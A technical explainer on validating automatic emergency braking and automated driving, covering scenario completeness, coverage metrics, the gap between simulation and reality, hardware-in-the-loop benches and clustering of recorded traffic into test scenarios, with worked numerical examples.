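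The formula requires the probability of every type, but nobody knows the probability of a type that nobody has seen. Hauer and colleagues therefore add an imaginary type with an assumed probability, scale the others down to make room, and simulate the draws many times. The simulation gives the number of recordings needed to have a chosen probability of seeing every type, including the imaginary one. If the team already has more recordings than that and has found nothing new, it can stop collecting. Adding an imaginary type with a probability of 1% to the example raises the requirement from 29 recordings to 299.

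They applied this to two collections of 50,000 recorded scenarios each, one for motorways and one for cities. With a 99% chance of seeing every type, the results were:

| Collection | How rare the imaginary type is | Recordings needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 45 known types | 1 in 1,000 | 4,594 | Stop |
| Motorway, 45 known types | 1 in 10,000 | 46,561 | Stop |
| Motorway, 45 known types | 1 in 100,000 | 512,982 | Continue |
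| City, 30 known types | 1 in 1,000 | 62,250 | Continue |
| City, 30 known types | 1 in 10,000 | 63,862 | Continue |
| City, 30 known types | 1 in 100,000 | 458,658 | Continue |

The number of known types has little effect on how many recordings are needed. A motorway collection with 15 types required nearly the same number as one with 45, because the rarest type determines how long the search takes. When the rarest type is the imaginary one, the calculation is essentially the zero-event rule from the previous section, which requires 3 ÷ p recordings for 95% confidence and 4.6 ÷ p for 99%. At 99% confidence, the rule gives about 46,050 recordings for a type that occurs once in 10,000 and 460,500 for one that occurs once in 100,000. The city simulation matches the second figure. The motorway simulation came out about 11% higher, which does not affect the decision.

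In the first city row, some known types are rarer than the imaginary one, occurring only once in 10,000 scenarios. The simulation includes the draws needed to see these types again. Finding a new type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios would take only about 4,600 recordings, so the method overstates the number of recordings needed when the list already contains rarer types.

The two collections in the table are invented, and Hauer and colleagues based only one of their four distributions, which has six types, on real driving data. A carmaker would have to use its own data. It would also have to choose the imaginary type's probability, for which there is no obvious value. The method also treats the recordings as independent draws from the same traffic, but an hour on one motorway in one rainstorm yields many similar scenarios, which carry less information than independent draws would. Hauer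 and colleagues warn that more recording in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

Even when the assumptions behind it hold, a "complete" set of scenario types can still miss types rarer than a chosen threshold. If a car meets one scenario per kilometre and a million customers each drive 15,000 km a year, a type with a probability of one in 100,000 occurs 150,000 times a year across the fleet. A team that stopped after 50,000 recordings would have had a 61% chance of never seeing it. Many such types will be harmless, but a harmless situation that nobody thought of is a likely place for a false activation of automatic emergency braking (AEB).

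### Coverage by a stated measure

Supporters of scenario-based testing can reply that full coverage is unnecessary. A team can state how it measures coverage, set a target and test until it reaches it. Zhao and colleagues propose a simple ratio:

r = tests with a verified safe result ÷ minimum number of tests required for the operational design domain

If the domain requires 10,000 tests and 9,700 end safely, r is 0.97. An authority would set the threshold, with separate treatment for situations that no system could survive. The denominator is hard to determine because the number of tests required depends on how much of the parameter space one test may represent. Zhao and colleagues call it optimistic to assume that the field has settled this.

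Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2023), in *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently*, give each test an explicit volume. They treat a concrete scenario as a point in the parameter space and draw an ellipsoid around it, within which no further test is necessary. A scenario x lies within the ellipsoid around the tested scenario x̂ if

Σⱼ ((xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) ÷ pⱼ)² ≤ 1

where pⱼ is the tolerance for parameter j. Suppose the parameters are the speeds at which a car enters and leaves a junction, with a tolerance of 5 km/h for each. A test with 50 and 30 km/h then just covers a drive with 53 and 34 km/h, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, but not one with 54 and 34 km/h.

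The covered volume is the total space inside the ellipsoids, with overlaps counted once. As recordings accumulate, new ones increasingly fall into space that is already covered, so the volume grows more slowly. Glasmacher and colleagues fit a curve to this growth and define coverage as the current volume divided by the limit the curve approaches. For 13,599 pairs of entry and exit speeds from inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions, they estimated a coverage of 81.52%.

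This percentage assumes that the system behaves alike throughout each ellipsoid, which is the smoothness assumption again. It also assumes that the two speeds describe everything relevant about a junction, although they leave out the weather and the distance to other road users. Because the limit comes from the recordings, situations that never occur in them are missing from both the total and the covered part, so 100% would not mean that the list of scenario types was complete. The estimate was also unstable in a larger set of about 1.6 million trajectories, where rare recording errors kept adding new "covered" space and the curve did not settle.

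Like a grid, this measure becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. With a tolerance of a tenth of each parameter's range, covering a space of two parameters takes at least 32 ellipsoids, and covering a space of 15 takes at least 2.6 × 10¹⁵. A measure like this is therefore practical only for a few parameters at a time, and the choice of parameters matters as much as the percentage covered.

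Recording enough real traffic is expensive too. Glasmacher and colleagues assume that labelling a 10-second scenario costs €740 if it was recorded from a car and €90 if it was recorded by a drone. At those prices, labelling the 512,982 motorway scenarios in Hauer and colleagues' example would cost about €380 million for car recordings or €46 million for drone recordings.

Aviation has a similar approach. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) builds on a proposal by EASA, the European aviation safety agency, and the supplier Collins Aerospace to divide the operating conditions into subspaces and check that each contains enough examples. The paper makes this check exhaustive, after reducing the number of dimensions to keep the computation manageable. It also notes a known weakness of such criteria, that spreading tests evenly may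 put the effort in the wrong places.

The industry has not yet settled how much test coverage to require. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods that involved practitioners, found only one study on the completeness of tests for end-to-end driving systems, in which a single learned model handles most of the driving task. That study varied real scenarios based on how their parameters occur together. The practitioners considered the study highly relevant, but defining coverage targets and judging what coverage is achievable remained difficult.

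*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) states that no meaningful coverage criteria exist for choosing tests for autonomous vehicles. That is too strong if it means that coverage can't be measured, since Glasmacher and colleagues measure it. But there is no established way to convert a figure such as 81.52% into an expected number of crashes or false activations, and an authority would need one to decide whether 81.52% is enough.

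## What can simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests not show?

The counts in the previous section assume that a simulated run ends as the same situation would end on the road. But a simulator computes the outcome from approximate models of the sensors, the road, the car and the other road users. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can make test results misleading. If the simulated world is easier than the real one, the tests miss real failures and create false confidence. If it is harder, the tests produce failures that would not happen on the road, and engineers spend time on faults in the simulator.

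### An emergency stop, model by model

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) approaches a stationary car at 80 km/h. In the simulator, the system starts full braking at a distance of 28.4 m, the car decelerates at 9 m/s², and it stops 1 m short, so the system passes the test. The table shows what would happen on a real road with the same software if one of the simulator's models were slightly wrong.

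| Model | Difference on the real road | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The radar or camera places the other car 2 m too far away | Impact at 15 km/h |
| Road and weather | The surface allows only 8 m/s² | Impact at 22 km/h |
| Vehicle dynamics | The brakes take 0.15 s longer to reach full force | Impact at 23 km/h |
| Timing | The braking command arrives 0.1 s later | Impact at 17 km/h |

With all four errors at once, the car would hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h. The errors could also have the opposite sign, and then the simulator would produce crashes that the real car avoids.

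Sensor models are the hardest to get right. A simple one adds random noise to the other car's true position, which the simulator knows. A real radar also receives echoes from guard rails, bridges and manhole covers, and glare, dirt and spray degrade a real camera's image. Leaving out these effects distorts the results for false activations even more than for missed ones. If the simulated radar returns no echo from a steel plate in the road, the system will never brake for the plate, however many times the team runs the test.

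The models of the road and the car also contain errors. Braking distance depends on grip, which can change within a few metres, and on the tyres, the load and the temperature of the brakes. Some effects link two models, such as those of the car and the camera. Hard braking makes the nose of the car dip, which tilts the camera down.

A software-in-the-loop (SiL) simulator can miss timing errors because it can stop its clock while the computer works out the next step. If the software needs half a second to process an image, nothing in the simulated world moves during that time, whereas a real car at 80 km/h would travel 11 m.

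Other road users' behaviour doesn't fit into the table, because their reactions depend on what the tested car does. When a car brakes hard, the driver behind may brake, swerve or run into it, and a pedestrian may stop or start to run. A simulator needs a model of each person, including the driver of the tested car. General Motors avoids modelling that driver by using real drivers. AP's *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving* (2026) describes hundreds of volunteers sitting in real cars inside a 360-degree simulator, while instruments record their eye movements and signs of stress. The volunteers know that nothing can hit them, so they may react differently than they would on a road.

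### What a hardware bench makes real

On a hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) bench, the software runs on the control unit that will go into the car. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes a bench by the chip maker Nvidia with two servers. One generates the images that the car's cameras would deliver. The other holds the vehicle computer, which runs the complete, unmodified driving software and sends its commands back to the simulated car.

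Testing with the real processor removes most of the timing error because the processor takes as long as it would in the car. The test also includes the effects of any overload or lost messages. Some benches contain other real parts. The one in *Design and Hardware in the Loop Testing of AEB Controllers* (2022) connects a production brake-by-wire unit, which sets the brake force electronically, to a real-time driving simulator, so the unit's delay no longer has to be modeled.

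The road, the traffic and the sensor signals remain simulated. If the bench sends the control unit a ready-made list of objects, the test skips object recognition. If it sends artificial images, the unit has to recognise computer-generated objects. In the example above, the bench would reveal the late braking command but not the radar's 2 m error.

The bench must also run in real time because the control unit has its own clock. The unit calculates how fast an object is approaching by comparing its positions at different moments. If the bench played a scene ten times too fast, a car closing at 10 m/s would appear to close at 100 m/s, and the system would react to the wrong speed. Engineers can't speed up the unit's clock without changing the hardware they want to test. One bench can therefore complete at most 8,640 ten-second tests a day, even without pauses between them.

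*Mind the Gap!* (2021), a comparison of virtual and physical tests of lane-keeping software, uses "hardware-in-the-loop" differently, to mean driving a physical car.

### The same scenario on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how well simulated results carry over to a real car. In their scenario, an automated car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops in the road and then walks on. They built a digital copy of a Californian test site from laser scans and photographs, and simulated 1,294 combinations of when the pedestrian sets off, how far the pedestrian walks before stopping, and how long the pause lasts. In 2% of the simulations, the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian, which they counted as unsafe.

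They then tried seven of the combinations on the track, several times each, with a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform.

| Result in simulation | Combinations | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe combinations | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was a good guide to where the car would fail. The 23 track runs chosen with its help produced six failures. If 2% of all combinations were also unsafe on the track, 23 runs with random combinations would probably have produced none. Such guidance is useful because track time is scarce. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

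A safety argument depends more on the runs that the simulator predicted to be safe, and there is little evidence about these. One unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 30%. That run was a near miss, in which the car's centre came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. In another combination, the simulated distance was 4.78 m, but the distances in the five track runs ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m.

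Part of this spread comes from the track, not the simulator. The platform could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand after a countdown. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated the actual timings from four track runs, five times each. They compared the car's paths using a measure on which two paths 1 m apart everywhere score 1. The simulations differed from the track run by 0.9 to 1.4 on average, and from one another by 0.2 to 0.4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled the effect of a slight slope inaccurately. The team concluded that the simulation was realistic enough to find promising tests, but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

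Track tests also miss some situations. The simulations showed a second group of unsafe combinations, in which pedestrians set off late, but the equipment made these hard to stage, so nobody checked whether those failures were real.

### The same scenario in two simulators

Comparing two simulators shows how much a result depends on the tool, though not which simulator is right. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a driver-assistance system that warns of pedestrians. They made the scene as simple as they could, with one car on a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings or shadows. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous scenarios, and produced 400 in each simulator. The system failed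 to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones.

These totals suggest that the two simulators agree. However, when the team ran each simulator's scenarios in the other, many of the failures disappeared:

| Failures found in | Re-run in | Still failures | Pedestrian now detected | Car and pedestrian no longer close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan (229) | Pro-SiVIC | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
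| Pro-SiVIC (236) | PreScan | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

The largest group of discrepancies arose from movement, not pedestrian recognition. The car and the pedestrian started from the same positions and speeds in both simulators but then moved differently, so the near-collision did not occur. In a further 38 scenarios, the system detected the pedestrian in PreScan but not in Pro-SiVIC. The simulators' pedestrian figures wore different clothes and moved their arms differently when running, and the camera and sensor models also differed. The only consistent finding about the system was that it failed in every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more.

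Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this advice for lane-keeping software. Two general-purpose simulators predicted failures better together than either did alone when failures predicted by both took priority. However, the study judged the predictions against a digital twin, a third simulator matched to one particular vehicle. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) also prioritizes agreement between simulators in the search for test cases.

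Counting only failures that occur in both simulators is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it can increase false confidence. This rule would discard 151 of the 229 PreScan failures. Some of these may be faults of PreScan, while others may be real weaknesses that Pro-SiVIC is too simple to reveal. Nobody tested these scenarios with a real car, so the experiment does not show which are which.

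### The same scenario twice

The same simulator may give different results when a test is repeated. Fremont and colleagues saw this although their simulator was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. The variation therefore came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator. In another set-up, the warning system missed about one in five messages from the simulator Pro-SiVIC because its part of the simulation ran too slowly to receive them all. Borg and colleagues, who used this set-up, ran each scenario 20 times and took the most frequent result.

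*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes such differences in robots to programs running in parallel, varying computing times and communication delays. A message that arrives a few milliseconds late can change one decision and, as a result, the rest of the run.

A single pass is weak evidence because the same test can give different results on different runs. If a system fails a certain test in 10% of runs, it has a 90% chance of passing any single run, and a team needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating tests multiplies the number of runs, just as adding a parameter does. Engineers can make a simulator repeat a run exactly, which helps them find the cause of a fault, but the result is only one of several that could occur on the road.

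### Wrong in both directions

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that could separate sensor errors from errors in the car's motion. It compares four ways of testing a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks with obstacles. In the first, everything was simulated. In the second, the real car drove but received simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the real car drove with simulated objects added to its own sensor data. The fourth was entirely real.

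The tests also used two kinds of driving software. The modular kind detects obstacles with the depth sensor and then plans a path around them. The end-to-end kind is a single neural network that works from camera images. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

| Software and situation | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
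| Modular, obstacles in and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, same situation | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The same simulator thus produced false confidence for one kind of software and false alarms for the other. In the unfamiliar room, its results for the end-to-end software changed from false alarms to false confidence. A correction factor learned from one system would have made the simulator's results for the other less accurate.

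To find the cause, the team gave the modular software the exact positions of the obstacles instead of letting it detect them. The failures then disappeared on the real track as well, and the simulated path, which had been 1.37 m off, came within 0.25 m of the real one. At the same throttle setting, the simulated car also travelled 30% too far, and its left turns were 45% too tight. But the sensor data, not these motion errors, determined whether the car failed in this test.

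A model car indoors differs from a real one in traffic, so the percentages will not carry over. The team also ran all the driving software on the same workstation, which kept delays equal, so the experiment cannot show how much timing errors matter. The finding about sensors is still relevant to HiL benches, because the physical model car had the same weakness when it used simulated sensor data. It reproduced the motion almost perfectly in most tests but missed half of the modular software's failures.

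### What more computing power can and cannot fix

More computing power lets a team simulate more scenarios, but it does not correct a wrong model. Suppose the team had simulated the modular software's obstacle test 8,000 times instead of 8, without a failure. By the zero-event rule, they could have correctly stated with 95% confidence that the simulated car's failure rate was below 0.04%, but the real car failed in half of its runs.

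More computing power can help indirectly, by allowing more detailed models of radar waves or tyres and by letting a team repeat a test with slightly different assumptions. If engineers repeat the 80 km/h stop with delays of up to 0.2 s and decelerations from 7 to 9 m/s², they will see that a margin of 1 m is too small. However, they need measurements from real cars to know how far to vary each value, and they can't vary an effect that is missing from the model.

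Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 review, 76% try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Most also take measurements, but only 61 use measures from more than one area, such as sensor data, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. The review found that even these do not show which discrepancies change the result of a test. A simulated image may look wrong to a person and not affect the software, or look perfect and cause a failure.

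### Checking a bench for a purpose

No model is right in every respect, so engineers ask whether a test bench is good enough for a particular use. Steimle and colleagues call results "sufficiently valid" if they are accurate enough for a stated purpose, such as approving a car. They argue that a label like SiL (software-in-the-loop) isn't enough to decide this, because one bench may offer several models of the same thing. For example, a simple vehicle model treats the left and right wheels as one, which may suffice for braking in a straight line on dry asphalt, but not if the right wheels are on ice.

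Steimle and colleagues therefore propose describing each bench configuration, meaning the bench with a particular choice of models and settings, and matching it to the needs of each test case. For automatic emergency braking, a team might test the braking logic at thousands of speeds and distances in software-in-the-loop simulation, processing delays on a hardware-in-the-loop bench, and the response to a steel plate on a track with a real radar. At present, experts usually choose the models by hand and compare graphs of simulated and measured runs by eye. Steimle and colleagues want to automate the assignment, but their method still relies on expert judgement for some inputs.

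Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues, in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, replace the comparison by eye with a calculation. They work at Daimler Truck and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and presented the method at a vehicle-safety conference in 2023. They distinguish full validation, which needs repeated runs on both the bench and the track, from a plausibility check, which compares one run of each. A bench run and a track run match if they meet two conditions:

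1. All pass/fail results are the same, for instance whether the truck collided, warned the driver and braked fully.
2. The movements are similar. The differences in position, speed and heading must all stay below set thresholds.

The team set the thresholds by repeating the same track test several times and measuring how much the runs differed. A simulated run may differ from a track run by about as much as track runs normally differ from one another.

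They applied the check to a truck's production software. In the first scenario, the truck approaches a stationary car at motorway speed and AEB has to act. The simulation agreed with all five track runs on pass or fail, but the simulated and real movements were similar enough in only three. In the second scenario, the truck turns right across a pedestrian's path and a different system has to brake. The simulation matched two of three track runs. In the third run, the simulated system braked but the real one did not, so the driver had to. Simulation alone would not have revealed this missed activation.

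The team deliberately falsified the simulated sensor's distance to the stationary car, which made the truck brake earlier. The pass/fail results still matched those from the track, but the positions differed too much in all five comparisons, so the check rejected the simulation. Comparing only pass/fail results would have missed the faulty sensor model, which might have given wrong results at another speed.

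The check's thresholds widen as the track runs vary more, so it is easiest to pass where real behaviour is least predictable. The position threshold was 2.4 m for the motorway scenario and 6.7 m for the turn, where the team had only three track runs to calculate it from. A match also applies only to the concrete scenario that the team tested. Extending it to rain or half the speed requires another smoothness assumption, about the simulator's error.

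Models that have each passed their own test may still not work in combination. In *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing*, Schütt, Steimle and colleagues treat the quality of single models separately from that of the coupled simulation. When they wrote it, they knew of no established method for validating models together with their coupling. For example, an accurate vehicle model and an accurate camera model can still produce wrong images if the camera model receives the car's position a tenth of a second late.

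An international standard now addresses the simulation as a whole. According to ISO (2026), the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/PAS 34506:2026 sets out criteria and procedures for assessing the virtual environments in which automated driving systems are tested, in both open and closed loop. ISO published it in October 2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists its three levels:

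- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process by which its makers developed it
- the way in which testers use it

A comparison like the one at Daimler Truck belongs to the first level. The second level covers how carefully the makers built the simulator and how they control changes to it. An assessor also needs to know this because nobody can compare every scenario with a track run. The third covers the risk that someone uses a good simulator for an unsuitable purpose, such as judging false activations with a radar model that leaves out unwanted echoes.

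The standard gives developers and authorities a common method for supporting evidence under a new UN regulation on automated driving. It does not assess individual sensor or vehicle models, or the driving system itself, so a qualified environment may still contain a sensor model that needs its own validation. The standard is also written for automated driving, not driver assistance. For systems such as AEB, a separate specification, ISO/TS 21934-2 (ISO, 2024), covers estimating the safety benefit of pre-crash technology by simulation. It is meant to make results from different tools comparable, but Borg and colleagues' two simulators show how much those results can differ.

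### Simulators built from recorded drives

Neural simulators, a newer kind, reduce the sensor error by building their scenes from real recordings. Many use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded street as a large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. The computer can then draw the street from positions where the recording car never was. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) tests driving software in two such simulators, Nvidia's AlpaSim and HUGSIM, which is built from four public collections of recorded drives.

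The images contain the clutter, lighting and wear of real streets, which artists tend to leave out when they draw scenes by hand. The model-car experiment suggests that these details matter, because the mixed-reality setting, which had real backgrounds, reproduced the real failures best. Many more scenes also become available. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes a competition in AlpaSim with thousands of undisclosed scenes from ten countries. The driving software has to fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every 0.1 s. These limits reproduce some of the constraints of a real car, but the software still doesn't run on the car's own control unit.

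Neural simulators also allow a better test than comparing the software's planned path with the one the human driver took. KE:SAI, which co-organises the competition, gives the example of a drive recorded at 100 km/h. A car that slows to 70 km/h in its lane deviates from the recording by 18.75 m on average, while one that swerves 1.8 m off the road deviates by only 0.90 m. Emergency braking departs from any recording in which the driver did not brake, so a test cannot judge the software by its similarity to the recording.

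How much a neural simulator can show depends on how far the car strays from the recorded path. An earlier benchmark, NAVSIM, draws no new images as the car moves. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the driving software plans four seconds ahead from recorded images, and a simple vehicle model follows the plan while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. A later version adds images that the simulator drew in advance from other positions. AlpaSim runs a full closed loop and draws new images after every action.

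When a simulated car leaves the recorded path, there is no photograph of what its camera would have seen. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) simulates a car that changes lanes although the recorded one did not, so it checks the generated images by comparing the outlines of the vehicles in them with the expected outlines. This can detect a missing or misplaced car. It cannot show whether the spray, the reflections or the texture of a coat are right, and these may determine whether the software recognises a pedestrian. No method can recover what no camera recorded, such as a child behind a parked van.

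AEB is one of the easier cases for simulating images because it mostly brakes in a straight line. If the recorded driver kept a steady 50 km/h and the system brakes at 9 m/s², the simulated car is 4.5 m behind the recorded one after one second. The recording car passed that spot a moment earlier, so its camera captured a real view of the street from there.

The other road users are harder to simulate. If they repeat their recorded movements, the car behind drives into the braking car, and the collision can't be used to judge AEB. If a model controls them, their reactions need checking, but the recording contains only what people did when the car did not brake. *ReactDrive* (2026), which presents a system for generating such reactions, measures how far the other vehicles deviate from their recorded movements when the tested car keeps to its recorded path. When the tested car's actions change,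 the evaluation relies on human viewers, who can tell whether a reaction looks natural but not whether the driver behind would have braked in time.

Near-collisions are also rare in recorded traffic, and de Gelder and Op den Camp's drone recordings contained none. A simulator built from ordinary drives therefore has the least data about the last second before a crash, when AEB has to act.

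## How does clustering turn recorded traffic into a short list of tests?

A grid of parameter values gives every combination equal weight, including those that never occur in traffic. Clustering instead groups recorded or simulated situations and uses one test to represent each group. The size of a group shows how many situations its test represents. An example with six cut-ins is enough to show the arithmetic.

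### Six cut-ins, step by step

Engineers first cut long recordings into separate situations and discard the stretches where nothing relevant happens. Kerber, Wagner and colleagues, in *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving*, did this with drone recordings of 110,516 vehicles on German motorways. They looked for lane changes, kept only the vehicles close enough to matter to the car being studied, and defined each scenario as running from the start of the first lane change to the end of the last. The result was 46,681 scenarios averaging 8.4 s. About 60% of the vehicles produced no scenario, because no vehicle around them changed lanes.

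Suppose that six cut-ins remain after this step, and that the engineers describe each by four features:

| Cut-in | Speed of the tested car | Closing speed | Gap | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 km/h | 5 km/h | 20 m | Dry |
| B | 70 km/h | 10 km/h | 20 m | Dry |
| C | 70 km/h | 10 km/h | 30 m | Dry |
| D | 100 km/h | 20 km/h | 50 m | Dry |
| E | 110 km/h | 25 km/h | 60 m | Dry |
| F | 100 km/h | 30 km/h | 10 m | Wet |

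In cut-in F the time-to-collision (TTC) is 1.2 s. In the other five it is more than 7 s.

Watanabe, Malý and colleagues warn in *Methodology of Scenario Clustering for Predictive Safety Functions* that a single unnecessary feature can change the groups considerably. They also recommend merging values that make no difference to the sensors, so that sunlight and headlights, for example, both count as lights.

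Next, the engineers need a number for how much two cut-ins differ, and they cannot simply add kilometres per hour, metres and a wet road. A common solution is the coefficient that the statistician John Gower proposed in 1971. Each feature contributes a difference between 0 and 1, and the distance is the average of these contributions:

- for a number, |x − y| ÷ (largest − smallest value in the collection)
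- for a category, 0 if the two values are the same and 1 if they differ

B and D differ by 30 of the 50 km/h that the tested car's speeds span (0.6), by 10 of 25 km/h in closing speed (0.4) and by 30 of 50 m in the gap (0.6). Both roads are dry (0). The distance is therefore 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.40. The same calculation for every pair gives this table:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
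| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |

A widely used way to form groups from such a table is k-medoids. The engineer chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm looks for the k situations (the medoids) that lie closest to all the others. It minimises

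Σᵢ min d(i, m)

where d(i, m) is the distance from situation i to medoid m, and the minimum picks the nearest medoid. For k = 2, the algorithm could start with B and C, which have the smallest total distances to the other cut-ins. The distances from the remaining four to the nearer of these two add up to 1.60. Exchanging C for D lowers the sum to 0.85, and no further exchange lowers it again, so the algorithm stops. A, B and C form one group with B as its medoid, while D, E and F form the other with D as its medoid.

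The related k-means algorithm uses the average of each group as its centre. That average may be a cut-in that nobody drove, and categories such as dry and wet road have no average. A medoid is always a real member of the collection, which makes it easier to use as a test.

These two groups are a poor basis for testing automatic emergency braking (AEB). The tests would be B and D, with TTCs of 7.2 s and 9 s, and a system that triggers at 2 s would not brake in either. F, the only cut-in that calls for an emergency stop, would not be tested because D represents its group.

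### Choosing the number of groups

The silhouette width measures how well each situation fits its group. Let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

A value near 1 means that the situation sits firmly in its group, and a negative value means that it would fit better in another. A situation alone in its group gets 0 by convention. With two groups, B has a = 0.075 and b = 0.53, so s = 0.86. D has a = 0.35 and b = 0.42, so s = 0.16, which means that it hardly belongs with F. Averaging over all six cut-ins gives one figure for each number of groups:

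| Number of groups | Groups that k-medoids finds | Average silhouette width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C / D, E, F | 0.52 |
| 3 | A, B, C / D, E / F | 0.63 |
| 4 | A, B, C / D / E / F | 0.38 |

The engineer would choose three groups, and F would get its own test. By a rule of thumb that Watanabe and colleagues reproduce, an average above 0.70 indicates a strong structure, and an average from 0.51 to 0.70 indicates a reasonable one. An average from 0.26 to 0.50 indicates a weak structure that may be artificial, and a lower average indicates no structure worth mentioning.

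B is the medoid of its group because its distances to A and C add up to only 0.15. D and E form a group of two, so they are equally central, and Watanabe and colleagues pick at random in such cases. For a safety test, picking the harder of the two would make more sense.

Finally, each test gets a weight, the share of the collection that it represents. If group j has mⱼ of the N situations, and fⱼ is 1 when the system fails the group's test and 0 when it passes, then

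estimated share of failures = Σⱼ (mⱼ ÷ N) × fⱼ

A system that brakes needlessly only in test B would have an estimated failure share of 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. The estimate is right if the system also brakes needlessly in A and C, which nobody has tested. The weights also depend on where the situations came from. Weights from a collection of crashes are shares of crashes, so they don't measure how often a system would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

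### Merging from the bottom up

Hierarchical clustering starts with every situation as its own group and keeps merging the two nearest groups until only one is left. The engineer then looks at the tree of mergers, called a dendrogram, and decides where to cut it, so the number of groups does not have to be set in advance.

The algorithm needs a rule for the distance between groups that have several members. Complete linkage uses the largest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, and average linkage uses the mean of all these distances. With the six cut-ins, both rules first produce the three groups from the table above. Complete linkage then merges F with D and E, because their largest distance is 0.60, compared with 0.65 between the other two groups. Average linkage instead merges the five dry cut-ins, at a mean distance of 0.49, and leaves F alone. An engineer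 who can run only two tests would test the dangerous cut-in under only one of the two rules.

Density-based clustering works differently again. It looks for regions where many situations lie close together and leaves isolated ones outside every group.

Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2022), in *Toward Unsupervised Test Scenario Extraction for Automated Driving Systems*, compared all three approaches on drone recordings of a junction in Aachen. They kept only encounters in which the vehicles' paths came within 1 m of each other and the second vehicle reached that spot at most 3 s after the first had left it, leaving 369 encounters between two vehicles. They turned each encounter into a small map around the car, with positions, speeds and accelerations stored in cells 1 m wide, and then clustered the maps.

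The reference was a rule-based program, written for this junction, that sorts encounters into ten types, such as one vehicle following another. Each cluster was labelled with the most common type among its members, and accuracy was the share of encounters whose type matched their cluster's label. Putting everything into one cluster would score 35%, because one vehicle followed another in 130 of the encounters. Hierarchical clustering did best, reaching 76% accuracy with 20 clusters and 84% with 41 before levelling off. Density-based clustering did clearly worst.

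Weber and colleagues suggest using this curve to balance accuracy against test effort. It shows how much accuracy the last few clusters add, but the score naturally tends to rise with the number of clusters and would reach 100% with 369. A good average can also hide bad clusters. With 20 clusters, one group of 26 encounters had an accuracy of only 35% because it mixed vehicles that followed each other with vehicles that turned, so a single test for that group would miss much of what it contains.

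### What counts as similar

The algorithms use only the distances between scenarios, so the similarity measure determines which differences can affect the clusters. Most of the measures below leave out or give little weight to something important for AEB, often speed.

Watanabe and colleagues built a catalogue of test scenarios for systems that warn, brake or steer. They took rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They included near-crashes because crash records contain no situations in which an intervention would have been unjustified. They measured the distance between scenarios using Gower's scheme, but added the features' contributions instead of averaging them. Two of the eight features are speeds, and the other six are categories or ranks, such as the traffic density and whether the driver braked or steered.

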